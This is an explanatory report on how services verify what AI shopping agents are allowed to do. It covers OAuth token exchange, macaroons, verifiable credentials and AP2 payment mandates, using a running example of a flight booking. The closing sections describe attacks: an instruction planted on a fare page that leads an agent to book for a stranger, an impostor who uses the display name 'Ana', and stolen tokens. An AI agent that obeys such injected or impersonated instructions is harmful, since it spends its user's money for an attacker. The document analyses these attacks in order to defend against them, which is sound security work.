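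*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) tested a more automatic approach for company networks. A small model compares the user's request with a catalog of permissions and selects the relevant ones before any agent starts work. With a catalog of more than 3,100 operations, it retrieved a perfect set for over 90% of requests, in about 17 milliseconds. It also removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had with all of the user's rights. But it still made errors in up to one request in ten, which is too many for Ana to skip the review when making a purchase.

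### The same idea in OAuth

Ana doesn't need a signing key of her own if the airline uses OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one app limited access to their account with another. South and colleagues use the example of a calendar service that reads a traveler's itinerary from an airline. With an agent, the steps might be:

1. The agent sends Ana to the airline's own login page, so it never sees her password.
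2. The page shows her what the agent is asking to do, and she approves or refuses.
3. If she approves, the airline's authorization server (the program that issues its tokens) gives the agent an access token with those limits.
4. The agent sends the token with its requests, even after Ana has gone to bed.

Ana's approval on the login page is the handoff. The authorization server records it and signs a token that the booking service can check.

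OAuth traditionally describes permissions with short labels called scopes, such as "bookings". Such a label can't express a limit like "one flight, at most 400 euros". NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions. *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (2026), gives an example of the rules a service can then apply, in which an invoice agent may make a payment only if the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and the payment's risk score is below 70.

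An ordinary OAuth token may still not identify the individual agent. It often names the client, meaning the product that registered with the airline, and one registration can cover many agents. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the IETF, McGuinness (2026) therefore argues for always naming the agent separately.

Token exchange provides a way to do this. The agent's software sends the authorization server one token that represents Ana and another that represents the agent. The server can return a new token that names both, with the agent in a field called "act", for actor. For Ana's booking, the token might contain:

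| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The airline's authorization server | Who issued this? |
| sub | Ana | Whose rights are these? |
| act | Ana's assistant | Who is using them? |
| aud | The airline's booking service | Where does the token work? |
| authorization_details | One flight, at most 400 euros | What does it permit? |
| exp | 6:00 tomorrow | When does it stop working? |
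| cnf | A hash of the assistant's public key | Which key must the sender hold? |

The server doesn't have to name both parties. Under the standard, a request that includes only Ana's token can produce only an impersonation token. The standard also lets the server accept exchange requests without checking who is asking, although it warns that anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for others. To prevent this, the server can authenticate the requester and check the optional "may_act" field in Ana's token, which names who may act for her.

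The last field in the table makes the token key-bound. One method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the agent signs a short statement with each request, containing the request's address and type, the time and a unique number. The booking service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the hash in the token. NIST says that DPoP can mitigate many token thefts by agents and people.

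Software normally sends these tokens with requests to a programming interface, which it uses instead of web pages. But many agents click through the same pages as people. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South points out that such agents effectively impersonate their users and bypass the controls on the programming interface. To see Ana's permission, an airline would have to offer agents such an interface or change its website to accept tokens.

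### The airline's check

When a request arrives with a token and a signed proof from the agent, the airline can run the following procedure, refusing the request at the first "no".

1. Issuer: does the airline accept tokens from the issuer named in this one?
2. Signature: does the token's signature match that issuer's public key?
3. Audience: is the token meant for this booking service?
4. Expiry: is the token still within its time limit?
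5. Scope: does the permission cover this exact request, and is any of it left to use?
6. Agent key: did the key named in the token sign the proof, and is the proof for this request?
7. Revocation: is the permission still in force, or has Ana or the issuer withdrawn it?

The first two checks must pass before the airline relies on any other field, since anyone can write "Ana" in a token. McGuinness also recommends that services consider the user and the agent as a pair, at least for sensitive requests. For example, the airline might allow Ana's assistant to act for Ana but not for other customers.

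Suppose that at two in the morning Ana's assistant finds a seat for 390 euros and requests it. The impostor in case 1, by contrast, has no permission and has written itself a token, signed with its own key.

| Check | Ana's assistant | Impostor with a homemade token |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The airline's own server: yes | It names the airline's server: yes |
| Signature | Matches: yes | Doesn't match the server's key: no, so refuse |
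| Audience | This booking service: yes | Not reached |
| Expiry | Four hours left: yes | Not reached |
| Scope | 390 is within 400, and no flight booked yet: yes | Not reached |
| Agent key | The assistant's key signed the proof: yes | Not reached |
| Revocation | Ana hasn't withdrawn it: yes | Not reached |

If the impostor named itself as the issuer, the signature would match but the first check would fail. If it sent no token, the airline would refuse. If it opened its own account, it could get a genuine token, but that token would carry the rights of the impostor's account and give no access to Ana's card. None of these results depends on how the impostor types or scrolls, or on which model it runs.

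If the assistant tries to book a second flight, that request should fail too, although its token still has a valid signature and four hours left before it expires. The token can't record its own use, so before the airline accepts another request, it has to record that the permission is used up. Otherwise, two requests sent at the same moment could both succeed.

### When one agent employs another

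Ana's assistant might find a suitable fare and pass the purchase to a specialized booking agent. The airline then receives a request from an agent that Ana has never heard of. A delegation chain links the request to her through the assistant, which received permission from Ana and gave permission to the booking agent.

Permissions should only shrink along the chain. If K₀ is the set of things Ana may do, K₁ what she lets the assistant do, and K₂ what the assistant lets the booking agent do, then

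K₂ ⊆ K₁ ⊆ K₀

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. For a price limit, this means taking the lowest figure in the chain. If Ana allows 400 euros and the assistant allows 350, the booking agent can spend at most 350. If the assistant tries to allow 900, the limit remains 400. The same goes for time, where the earliest expiry applies.

Token exchange can handle such chains. The assistant asks the authorization server for a narrower token for the booking agent, and the server can list the assistant inside the "act" field as an earlier actor. The standard provides for this record but lets the server omit it. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different protocol, therefore overstates the problem when it says that exchange produces a token with no record of the original chain.

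Recording the delegation chain doesn't make permissions shrink along it, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out. In ordinary token exchange, the client requests a scope and the server decides what to grant. A careful server will compare the request with the permissions the assistant holds. But according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the structure of the exchange doesn't prevent a client from receiving a wider scope than an earlier agent in the chain had. Whether permissions shrink therefore depends on how each server is set up.

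### A token that can only get narrower

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, called a macaroon, that anyone holding it can restrict further without contacting the issuer. Holders can't remove a restriction, called a caveat, because each time one is added, the software combines it with the token's current signature to compute a new signature, which replaces the old one.

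In a toy version with small numbers, the airline starts from 321, a number it never reveals. Each new signature comes from adding the new item to the current signature, squaring the result, dividing by 1,009 and keeping the remainder.

| Step | Calculation | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| The airline creates permission number 17 | (321 + 17)² = 114,244 | 227 |
| The airline adds Ana's limit of 400 euros | (227 + 400)² = 393,129 | 628 |
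| The assistant adds its own limit of 350 euros | (628 + 350)² = 956,484 | 961 |

The assistant received the permission number, the 400-euro limit and the signature 628. It passes the permission number, both limits and the signature 961 to the booking agent. When the agent presents these, the airline starts from 321, repeats the three calculations and also gets 961. The airline then checks the price against both limits.

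Suppose the booking agent tries to buy the 390-euro seat, which is above its limit of 350. If it deleted that limit, the airline would compute a signature of 628, and if it changed the limit to 900, the airline would compute 967. Neither matches the 961 on the token. The agent could legitimately add a third limit of 900 and compute a new signature, 433. The airline would accept that signature but apply all three limits, and the lowest would still be 350.

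To delete the 350 successfully, the booking agent would need the earlier signature, 628. With numbers this small, it could find 628 by trying every possibility. A real macaroon uses HMAC, a function with so many possible results that trying them all is hopeless, and nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards.

Adding a caveat locally is also about 30 times faster than exchanging a token through a central server, according to tests by Veski and colleagues. Their system needed as little as a third of the network traffic. It operates within a single network and assumes that the agents' code can be trusted, even if the language models make mistakes. The speed matters most when agents divide a job into many small steps, and would hardly matter for a single airline booking.

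*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) classes macaroons as bearer credentials, so a thief who copies one can use it within its limits. In a presentation, Madden (2024) lists a required key among the OAuth fields that can serve as caveats, which would prevent this, but also notes that macaroons have no formal standard. Checking a macaroon requires the issuer's secret number or a request to somebody who has it, which is not a problem when the airline issues the macaroon itself. Anyone can check another kind of token, called a Biscuit, with a public key, but the calculations are slower and the tokens are larger.

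The airline can verify every limit in a macaroon, but not who added each one, because any holder can append any text. If the airline wants proof that a particular assistant hired a particular booking agent, each of the two has to sign its own step.

### Limits that apply to each agent separately

Shrinking permissions limit each branch of a chain but not the total across branches. Suppose the assistant gives each of two booking agents a macaroon with a limit of 350 euros. Both could buy a seat, for a total of 700 euros, without exceeding their limits. Both macaroons carry permission number 17, so the airline can prevent the second purchase by marking that number as used after the first. If the agents bought from different airlines, neither airline would know about the other's sale unless they shared a record.

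Permitted acts can also cause harm in combination. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent that may read documents and send email. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent send a confidential document to an outsider, and an ordinary token cannot forbid the combination. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the *Bounded Agents* system keeps a history of each session and refuses prohibited combinations. Its guarantee assumes that somebody has listed the right combinations and that the system decides on requests one at a time.

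### Withdrawing a permission

Suppose Ana decides at midnight not to go. If the airline both issued the permission and checks it, she can cancel it on the airline's website, and the seventh check will fail from then on. If the permission is a macaroon, canceling it also stops the booking agent, because the agent's narrower version carries the same permission number.

Permission is harder to withdraw when tokens are issued elsewhere. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another doesn't link the two closely, so the new token may keep working until it expires even if the original is canceled. South's white paper describes revocation as "largely unsolved" in such systems, and worse when agents can pass on narrowed tokens without contacting the issuer. *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, adopts the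 sensible rule that canceling one step invalidates every later step, but it doesn't define a way to notify services of the cancellation. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework can carry such messages if all the companies involved have adopted it.

If two customers use the same booking agent and one withdraws permission, the agent should still be able to act for the other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that treats permissions as a network and keeps an agent's access as long as one independent path to the agent remains. The same survey warns that a hired agent may keep working after the agent that hired it has changed its plan. For example, an assistant might switch to a cheaper train while the booking agent it hired is still buying the flight.

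Short-lived permissions limit the damage when a cancellation doesn't arrive. In Lampson and colleagues' system, a delegation might last 30 minutes, after which the delegate has to ask for a new one. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes. But Ana is asleep and can't renew anything. Lampson and colleagues had the same problem with programs that keep running after their users log out. They suggested an always-available helper that would renew permissions for the user until told to stop, but they hadn't worked out the details. The helper would have to be very secure, because a thief who controlled it could keep renewing Ana's permission after she had canceled it.

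South's white paper suggests limiting the number of operations as well. Software can do a lot in 30 minutes, so this may protect better than a time limit. If Ana permits the agent to book only one flight, a late cancellation of that permission can cost her at most one ticket of up to 400 euros.

### Long chains and several companies

As a chain gets longer, the airline has to decide how much of it to examine. RFC 8693, by Jones and colleagues, requires a service to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, with earlier actors listed for information. South's white paper argues that a service at the end of a chain must be able to verify the whole path back to the user. RFC 8693 doesn't meet that requirement, since the issuer's signature shows only that the issuer wrote down the earlier actors' names. McGuinness's draft states explicitly that the current issuer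 hasn't necessarily authenticated those actors. An airline can reasonably rely on the issuer's word if it trusts the issuer to have checked each step.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises organizations to set a maximum length for the delegation chains they control, but it doesn't propose a particular maximum. For outside agents, it advises them to at least limit the scope and lifetime of whatever they delegate.

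Companies that don't share a login system need a way to accept each other's tokens. McGuinness gives the example of Alice, whose employer's agent books a business trip. The employer's server issues a token that names Alice and the agent. The booking company exchanges it for a token of its own, then issues another for its internal booking tool. Alice remains the user throughout, while the current actor changes from the agent to the tool. This works if the booking company has already agreed to trust the employer's server. The draft standardizes how tokens name the parties, but the companies decide which agents may act for which users.

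The companies also have to agree on what a permission means. Suppose the assistant's maker has a scope called "travel.basic" and the airline has one called "bookings.write". To make sure that permissions only shrink when delegated, the airline must know whether its scope is narrower than the assistant's, which it can't tell from the names. Otsuka and colleagues report that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so software often can't make this check. They also found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that a service can verify cryptographically.

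South's white paper concludes that current standards work for an agent using several tools within one organization, and that most of the difficulties arise outside it. NIST likewise considers consumers' agents the harder case, because a company has little or no control over which agents its customers choose. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is exploring ways to give an agent its own login credential tied to its user, but NIST describes that work as early-stage. NIST also expects people to keep giving agents their passwords until the secure method is just as easy.

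## What do verifiable credentials and payment mandates add?

The airline can check a token that its own server issued, but some of the information it needs comes from other companies. Ana's bank may be the only one able to confirm that she is an adult with an open account, and her card company may want to see her 400-euro limit before it releases any money. A verifiable credential is a statement signed by an issuer, which a holder can present and a third party can check. A payment mandate is a signed record of what a principal allows an agent to buy, with its limits. The mandate can also tie the permission to one exact basket, which an ordinary access token usually doesn't do.

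### Proving one fact from a record

Suppose the airline lets customers pay a month later if they are adults with a bank account. Ana's bank knows both facts. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) describes the three roles that most identity systems share. The issuer, here the bank, creates and signs a credential. The holder, Ana, keeps it and presents it. The verifier, the airline, checks it and decides what to allow. The airline needs the bank's public key and a way to learn whether the bank has withdrawn the credential, but the two companies don't need a shared login system.

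Ana's credential might contain her name, address, date of birth and account status, plus a line stating that she is over 18. An ordinary signature covers the whole record, so deleting the address would make the check fail. Selective disclosure avoids this because the bank signs a hash of each line instead of the line itself. In a common format called SD-JWT, it works like this:

1. For each line, the bank picks a random string, called a salt, and computes a hash of the salt, the line's name and its value.
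2. The bank signs the list of hashes and gives it to Ana together with all the salts and values.
3. Ana sends the airline the signed list, but includes the salts and values for only two lines, "over 18: yes" and "account: open".
4. The airline computes the hashes of those two lines, finds them in the list and checks the bank's signature.

The airline also sees the other hashes, but can't work backwards from them to the values. Without the salts, it could hash every date in the past century, about 36,500 possibilities, and see which result matched the hash of Ana's birthday.

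The method can only reveal lines that the bank wrote. If the credential had a date of birth but no "over 18" line, Ana would need a zero-knowledge proof to show that she is over 18 without revealing the date. This is a calculation which shows that a statement about hidden data is true. Saavedra Martinez and Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, both mention this use. Neither method makes Ana anonymous by itself, since two services that receive the same signed list can compare their copies.

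### When the holder is an agent

Ana could give her agent the credential and its secret key. The agent would then prove to the airline that the holder is over 18, which is true of Ana but doesn't apply to a program. Sharing the credential would also have the same drawbacks as sharing a password.

Saavedra Martinez proposes a fourth role, the delegate, and a separate document called a delegation grant. Ana signs the grant, which names the agent and sets out what it may do and for how long. The agent has its own key and presents the grant along with Ana's credential. The airline accepts the request only if

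Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) = true

C is the set of credentials, π is the proof that the sender controls the right keys, and Δ is the chain of grants from a trusted starting point to the agent. P is the airline's own policy, and S is current information about which documents are still valid.

The grant does much the same job as the delegation token that South and colleagues proposed, but Saavedra Martinez designed it to work across several credential formats. Because the grant is separate from the credential, Ana can cancel the agent's permission without asking her bank for a new credential, and the bank never has to know that she uses an agent. The proposal is a conceptual framework, so how well it would work between real companies is still unknown.

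Lin and colleagues argue that a key doesn't prove who is operating an agent or which program is running, so their prototype adds a biometric check of the owner and a zero-knowledge proof that the agent ran the registered code. They report that a verifier can check the proof in milliseconds.

### What Ana signs before bed

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies these ideas to shopping. *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of the protocol (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), reports that version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google has since handed further work on the specification to the FIDO Alliance.

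AP2 divides Ana's permission into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate goes to the airline and covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the money: the card network, the airline's payment processor, and the credential provider, which holds Ana's card details and releases payment tokens. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds.

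The agent drafts both mandates but can't approve them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model involved, to show Ana the contents and get her consent. The airline hasn't put together a basket yet, so these are what AP2 calls open mandates, which contain limits instead of a final purchase.

| Open mandate | Limits Ana approves |
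|---|---|
| Checkout | One seat, on any flight from a list; only from the listed airlines |
| Payment | At most 400 euros; only to the listed airlines; only from her saved card; only together with the open Checkout Mandate above |
| Both | Only her agent's key can use them; they expire at 6:00 |

Splitting the permission also protects Ana's bargaining position. The price limit is in the Payment Mandate, so an airline that handles only the checkout doesn't need to learn that she would pay 400 euros for a 390-euro seat. An airline that also runs its own payment service would see the limit. Selective disclosure hides other preferences too. If Ana accepts three airlines, the agent shows each one only its own name on the list.

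"Ana signs" can mean two things. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows her wallet to sign with a key tied to a credential from an issuer such as her bank, and the airline then has to trust that issuer. Alternatively, the agent's maker can sign after showing her the screen. This is simpler to set up, but the signature proves only that the maker vouches for Ana's approval, and the airline has to decide whether to trust each maker.

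All software also has to read the limits the same way. The documentation defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, so 400 euros is written as 40000, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. If Ana's wallet wrote cents and the credential provider read euros, her 400-euro limit would be read as 40,000 euros.

For the basket, AP2 defines only two kinds of limit, on merchants and on items. It has no standard way to specify the passenger, so if a prompt injection led the agent to book a listed flight for a stranger, the purchase could pass every check. Companies may define new kinds of limit and rules for checking them. But AP2 requires a service to treat an unrecognized limit as failed, so adding a limit on the passenger's name would block the purchase at every airline that hadn't updated its software. Such an airline could ask Ana to come back and approve the final basket herself,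 but at two in the morning she would miss the fare.

### 390 euros, 430 euros and a second ticket

During the night the agent finds a listed flight for 390 euros. The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The airline writes out the basket, with the flight, passenger and price, and signs it.
2. The agent computes a hash of the signed basket and puts it into two new mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. It signs both with the key named in the open mandates. These are closed mandates, because they apply to one basket only.
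3. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures, expiry, payee, card and amount. If everything is in order, it issues a payment token for this basket.
4. The agent sends the airline the token and the open and closed Checkout Mandates. The airline checks that the hash matches its current basket and that the flight is on Ana's list.
5. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment.

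The shared hash is an example of transaction binding, which makes an approval valid for one exact transaction. If the airline raised the fare to 398 euros after the agent had signed, the new basket would have a different hash and the purchase would stop, even though 398 is within Ana's limit. A thief who copied the closed Payment Mandate couldn't attach it to another basket.

The payment companies receive the hash without needing to see the basket. They might still try to guess its contents by hashing likely baskets until one matched. AP2 prevents this by requiring the airline to use a type of signature that includes a random number, which acts as a salt.

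Here is how the first purchase compares with two others, one for a 430-euro seat and one for a second ticket at 380 euros after the first has gone through:

| Check | Who checks | 390 euros | 430 euros | Second ticket, 380 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, agent's key and expiry | Credential provider | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| At most 400 euros | Credential provider | Pass | Fail, so refuse | Pass |
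| Permission not yet used | Credential provider | Pass | Not reached | Fail, so refuse |
| Hash matches, flight on the list | Airline | Pass | Not reached | Not reached |
| Token belongs to this basket | Payment processor | Pass | Not reached | Not reached |

The credential provider returns a signed error for the 430-euro seat, and the agent never gets a payment token. The result is the same whether the agent misread the price or followed a planted instruction.

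The refusal in the last column depends on a check that is optional in AP2. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the shopping agent must not sign overlapping purchases under one open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier one failed. Credential providers, networks and payment processors "may" reject a second purchase. AP2's guidance is to treat every agent as a potential attacker, so it seems unwise to rely only on the agent's own software to enforce single use. Ana is safer with a credential provider that keeps its own record of purchases under each mandate.

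That record can also solve a problem from the previous section, where two airlines each sold Ana a ticket because neither knew about the other's sale. If her mandate allows only one card, both purchases have to go through the same credential provider, which can refuse the second.

The 390-euro purchase produces two signed receipts. The airline's Checkout Receipt contains the order number, and the payment processor's Payment Receipt contains the payment number. Each also includes the time, the result and a hash of the corresponding closed mandate. If Ana later disputes the charge, an investigator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the mandates, basket and receipts belong together.

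The investigator may have trouble obtaining the mandates. The card company has the Payment Mandate, but only the airline and the shopping agent are expected to be able to supply the Checkout Mandate. Either may have something to lose in the dispute. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone has to keep these records or how to retrieve them. It also doesn't specify who pays when the records show that the agent stayed within its limits but bought something Ana didn't want.

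### Two requests in the same second

Keeping a record isn't enough if two requests arrive together. Suppose a faulty retry leads Ana's agent to sign closed mandates for two tickets, at 390 and 380 euros, and send both at once. What happens depends on when the credential provider updates its record:

| Step | Check first, record later | Reserve first |
|---|---|---|
| 390-euro request arrives | Provider finds the permission unused | Provider marks the permission as reserved |
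| 380-euro request arrives a millisecond later | Provider finds the permission still unused | Provider finds it reserved and refuses |
| 390-euro payment goes through | Provider records one use | Provider records one use |
| 380-euro payment goes through | Provider records a second use | Doesn't happen |
| Ana pays | 770 euros | 390 euros |

To make the right-hand column work, the provider's database has to check the permission and reserve it in one indivisible step. Otherwise a second request can slip in between the two. A budget that covers several purchases needs the same treatment. If

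spent + reserved + new amount ≤ budget

then the database must add the new amount to the reserved total before it looks at any other request. AP2's rule for such budgets is to compare the request with the amount already spent and add it to the total after approval. A programmer who wrote this as two separate steps would reproduce the left-hand column.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the identity company ChainIT that explicitly requires the system to reserve the money before it issues a one-time credential for the payment. If the connection then drops before the provider learns whether the payment succeeded, the agent could buy a second ticket if the provider releases the money too early, and Ana could lose the flight if the provider holds it too long. The provider should normally hold the money until the payment processor confirms the result.

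*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested single use of mandates in a simulation at eBay, based on the first version of AP2. It compared a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates with one that also checked each request against the task, agent, merchant and type of action in the mandate, and recorded each mandate's nonce in an indivisible step. Some attacks reused a mandate for the same purchase, and others redirected it to a different merchant or task.

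The first verifier stopped none of the attacks and the second stopped all of them. In one test with a sample of 5,000, the second verifier also rejected no legitimate requests. When the researchers tested the two extra checks separately, each stopped attacks that the other missed. A thief can get past the record of used mandates by redirecting one that is still unused, and past the merchant check by repeating a purchase from the right merchant.

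The 0% and 100% results follow largely from the design, since the first verifier had no check that could have caught these attacks. The timing results are more informative. The second verifier averaged about 3.8 milliseconds for all its checks, including signatures and expiry dates, at 10,000 transactions a second, so speed is a poor reason to leave out the extra checks. But this was a Python program connected to a mock merchant, and a payment company with data centers on several continents might need longer to keep one shared record.

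To prevent the double purchase in the table, the provider would have to count uses of the open mandate that Ana approved. Recording nonces would not be enough, because the agent signed two different closed mandates, each of which would have its own nonce. Aviv and colleagues rated the danger of mandate reuse at 6.3 out of 10 when a single agent does it in sequence, and at 6.7 when several agents can do it at once.

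### Payment systems in use and on paper

AP2 is not yet ready to handle Ana's booking. Its sample programs use mock payment services, and Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment for their analysis, published in August 2026, so they built their own test system. They listed 48 threats, rated eight of them high in at least one of five possible setups, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. Many of the threats involve influencing the agent before anyone signs, so the signatures remain valid.

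The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, reached customers sooner. By October 2025 it was running Instant Checkout, which lets people buy products inside ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance*. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* describes the protocol as a direct connection between a chat product and a merchant's checkout, with payment through a Stripe token. Neither account explains who signs a purchase or which details the token fixes.

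Visa (2025) released its Trusted Agent Protocol to developers in the same month. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, and merchants check an agent's signature in much the same way, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. The merchant, or a network company working for it, also checks that the agent is in Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent can also send payment data and information about whether the customer already has an account.

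In a sample catalog-browsing request from Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, the agent's basic signature covers the website, the page, a one-hour lifetime and a nonce. The signature would help the airline recognize an approved shopping agent, but it doesn't replace a mandate. Visa's launch statement and developer overview mention no signature by the cardholder, so the airline would be relying on the agent's claim that Ana wants the ticket.

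Blackburn and colleagues' proposal is closer to AP2 in its aims. The system computes a hash of the whole payment instruction, including the payer, the receiving account, the amount and the fees. Money moves only if ten conditions hold, including current authority, a reserved amount, a matching hash and an unused one-time credential. The agent can make routine payments alone, but a new payee or an amount above the threshold requires a person with separate authority to approve that exact payment with a biometric check. If the threshold were 400 euros, the agent would have to wake Ana to approve the 430-euro seat. The paper describes an architecture and an example scenario but includes no test results.

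| Protocol | Who signs | What is bound | Who checks | What is left to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent | In Cloudflare's browsing example: website, page, time limit and nonce | The merchant or its network company | Visa's approval of the agent, and the agent's account of what the customer wants |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Not stated by EMARKETER or Agentic Payment Research | Not stated; payment uses a Stripe token | Not stated | At least OpenAI's checkout and Stripe's payment service |
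| Provable Authority | ChainIT signs the credentials; the agent proves it holds its session key | The exact payment, the reserved amount and the agent's session | The payment service, which also uses up the one-time credential | ChainIT's identity checks, the organization's own rules and the payment service |

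## When does a valid credential still admit the wrong agent?

A signed permission keeps out agents that Ana never authorized, as long as nobody else can use it and her own agent does what she asked. The airline's checks can still pass if a thief copies the permission, a web page misleads the agent that holds it, or a dishonest customer approves a purchase and later denies it. The damage in these cases depends largely on how much the permission allows and how soon somebody withdraws it.

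### A token in the wrong hands

Suppose a thief copies the access token from Ana's laptop before her agent has used it. If it is a bearer token, the thief can book a 390-euro seat before 6:00 without the agent's secret key, which a key-bound token would also require.

A theft in 2025 reached hundreds of organizations because one company held tokens for all of them. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for sales that connects to customers' other software. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025. They stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to applications such as Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the thieves exported large volumes of Salesforce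 customers' data from 8 August until at least 18 August. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

Those organizations had approved Drift's access, and the thieves used the tokens that recorded the approval, so they didn't need the organizations' passwords. More than five weeks passed between the intruders' reported access to the platform and the first known exports. Replacing the tokens in that time might have prevented the exports, but somebody would first have had to notice the break-in. Google later advised revoking and replacing the credentials of every application connected to Drift.

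Key-bound tokens would have helped only if the thieves couldn't get the keys as well. A secret key in a file next to the token is nearly as easy to steal as the token. A security chip gives better protection because it can sign with a key without ever releasing it. Here is how the choice affects a theft from Ana's laptop:

| What the agent uses | What the thief needs | What the thief can do |
|---|---|---|
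| Ana's password | A copy | Anything Ana can do on the account, until she changes the password |
| Bearer token | A copy | Buy one flight for at most 400 euros before 6:00 |
| Key-bound token, key in a file | Copies of both | The same |
| Key-bound token, key in a chip | A copy of the token and control of the laptop | The same, but only while in control of the laptop |

In the last row, the thief could try to have the chip sign proofs in advance and use them after losing control of the laptop. The airline can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a random number that the airline has just issued.

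Another defense is to keep reusable credentials away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called SUDP in which a separate program, the custodian, holds the credentials. The user approves a standardized description of one operation, and the custodian checks the approval and carries out the matching operation. The agent never sees the credentials, so it can't leak them even if it follows malicious instructions on a web page. But attackers can target the custodian instead, and one that holds thousands of customers' credentials would be as attractive a target as Salesloft was.

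### The confused deputy

Ana's own agent can also misuse its permission on somebody else's behalf. Norm Hardy described an early version of this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let its customers use a compiler and name a file where it would write debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

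One customer told the compiler to write its debugging information to the billing file. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the bills.

Hardy's remedy was to have customers pass the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't have passed one to the compiler.

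A prompt injection exploits Ana's agent in much the same way:

1. The agent opens a fare-comparison page on which somebody has planted an instruction to book the seat for a different passenger.
2. The model receives Ana's request and the page as one stream of text, and outputs a booking in the stranger's name.
3. The harness attaches Ana's token to the booking and signs the proof with the agent's key.
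4. The airline finds a genuine token, a genuine proof and a price of 390 euros, and accepts.

The harness signs after the model chooses an action, so the signature is valid whatever led to that choice. A stronger signature algorithm would not change this, and the attacker never needs to see Ana's token or the agent's key.

Published tests give little idea of how often this happens to customers. Attack success rates in the studies by Jain and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues ranged from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on how hard the attackers tried. These rates don't measure the share of real purchases that outsiders redirect.

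It is easier to work out how much damage a successful attack could do. If Ana's agent holds a permission for one flight, a hijacker can waste at most 400 euros. If it holds her password, the hijacker might spend her air miles, change her email address and cancel her other trips. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends that evaluations look at both what an agent did and what unauthorized effects were still possible. An agent that ignored every planted instruction in a test but held Ana's password throughout should score poorly on the second.

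### Where the passenger's name came from

Hardy's remedy only partly applies. The planted text can't give the agent a new permission, but the agent already has the one Ana gave it. Ana's permission would block the stranger's booking only if it named the passenger.

Ana can't list every detail in advance, though, because the agent has to learn some of them from web pages. The same survey proposes that information the agent finds may inform its decisions without granting it any authority. The agent can learn from a fare page that a seat costs 390 euros, but nothing on that page can authorize it to book for a different passenger.

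Software outside the model can enforce part of this rule. The survey describes ToolFence, a system that checks where the sensitive values in a tool call came from. For Ana's booking, the rules might allow the price to come from the airline's page but require the passenger's name to come from her instruction or her saved profile. A name from the fare-comparison page would fail the check even if the model had accepted it. This check has to run on the agent's side because the airline receives the name but not its source.

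The check gets weaker when Ana gives looser instructions. If she says "book a seat for whoever Tom suggests in his email", the name has to come from an email that an outsider may have written. The software also needs accurate records of where each piece of text came from, which are hard to keep once a model has summarized several pages into one paragraph.

Some harmful requests may bypass checks on tool calls, so ceLLMate, another system in the survey, intercepts the requests that the browser sends. If its rules allowed purchases only at the three airlines on Ana's list, an agent that had read a planted instruction couldn't submit her details to a fourth website, but it could still book the wrong passenger at one of the three.

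### An agent that mistakes a stranger for Ana

If an agent accepts instructions by message, a stranger may be able to direct it without planting text on a web page. Suppose Ana's agent has a chat account. A stranger sets their display name to "Ana", tells the agent that they lost their phone and have a new number, and asks it to book Friday's flight for a colleague. If the agent relies on the display name, it will assume the message is from Ana and send the request to the airline.

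The airline's checks pass here too, because they authenticate the agent to the airline without verifying that the person instructing the agent is Ana. The delegation chain starts with a person, and if the agent is wrong about who that person is, every later signature records the mistake.

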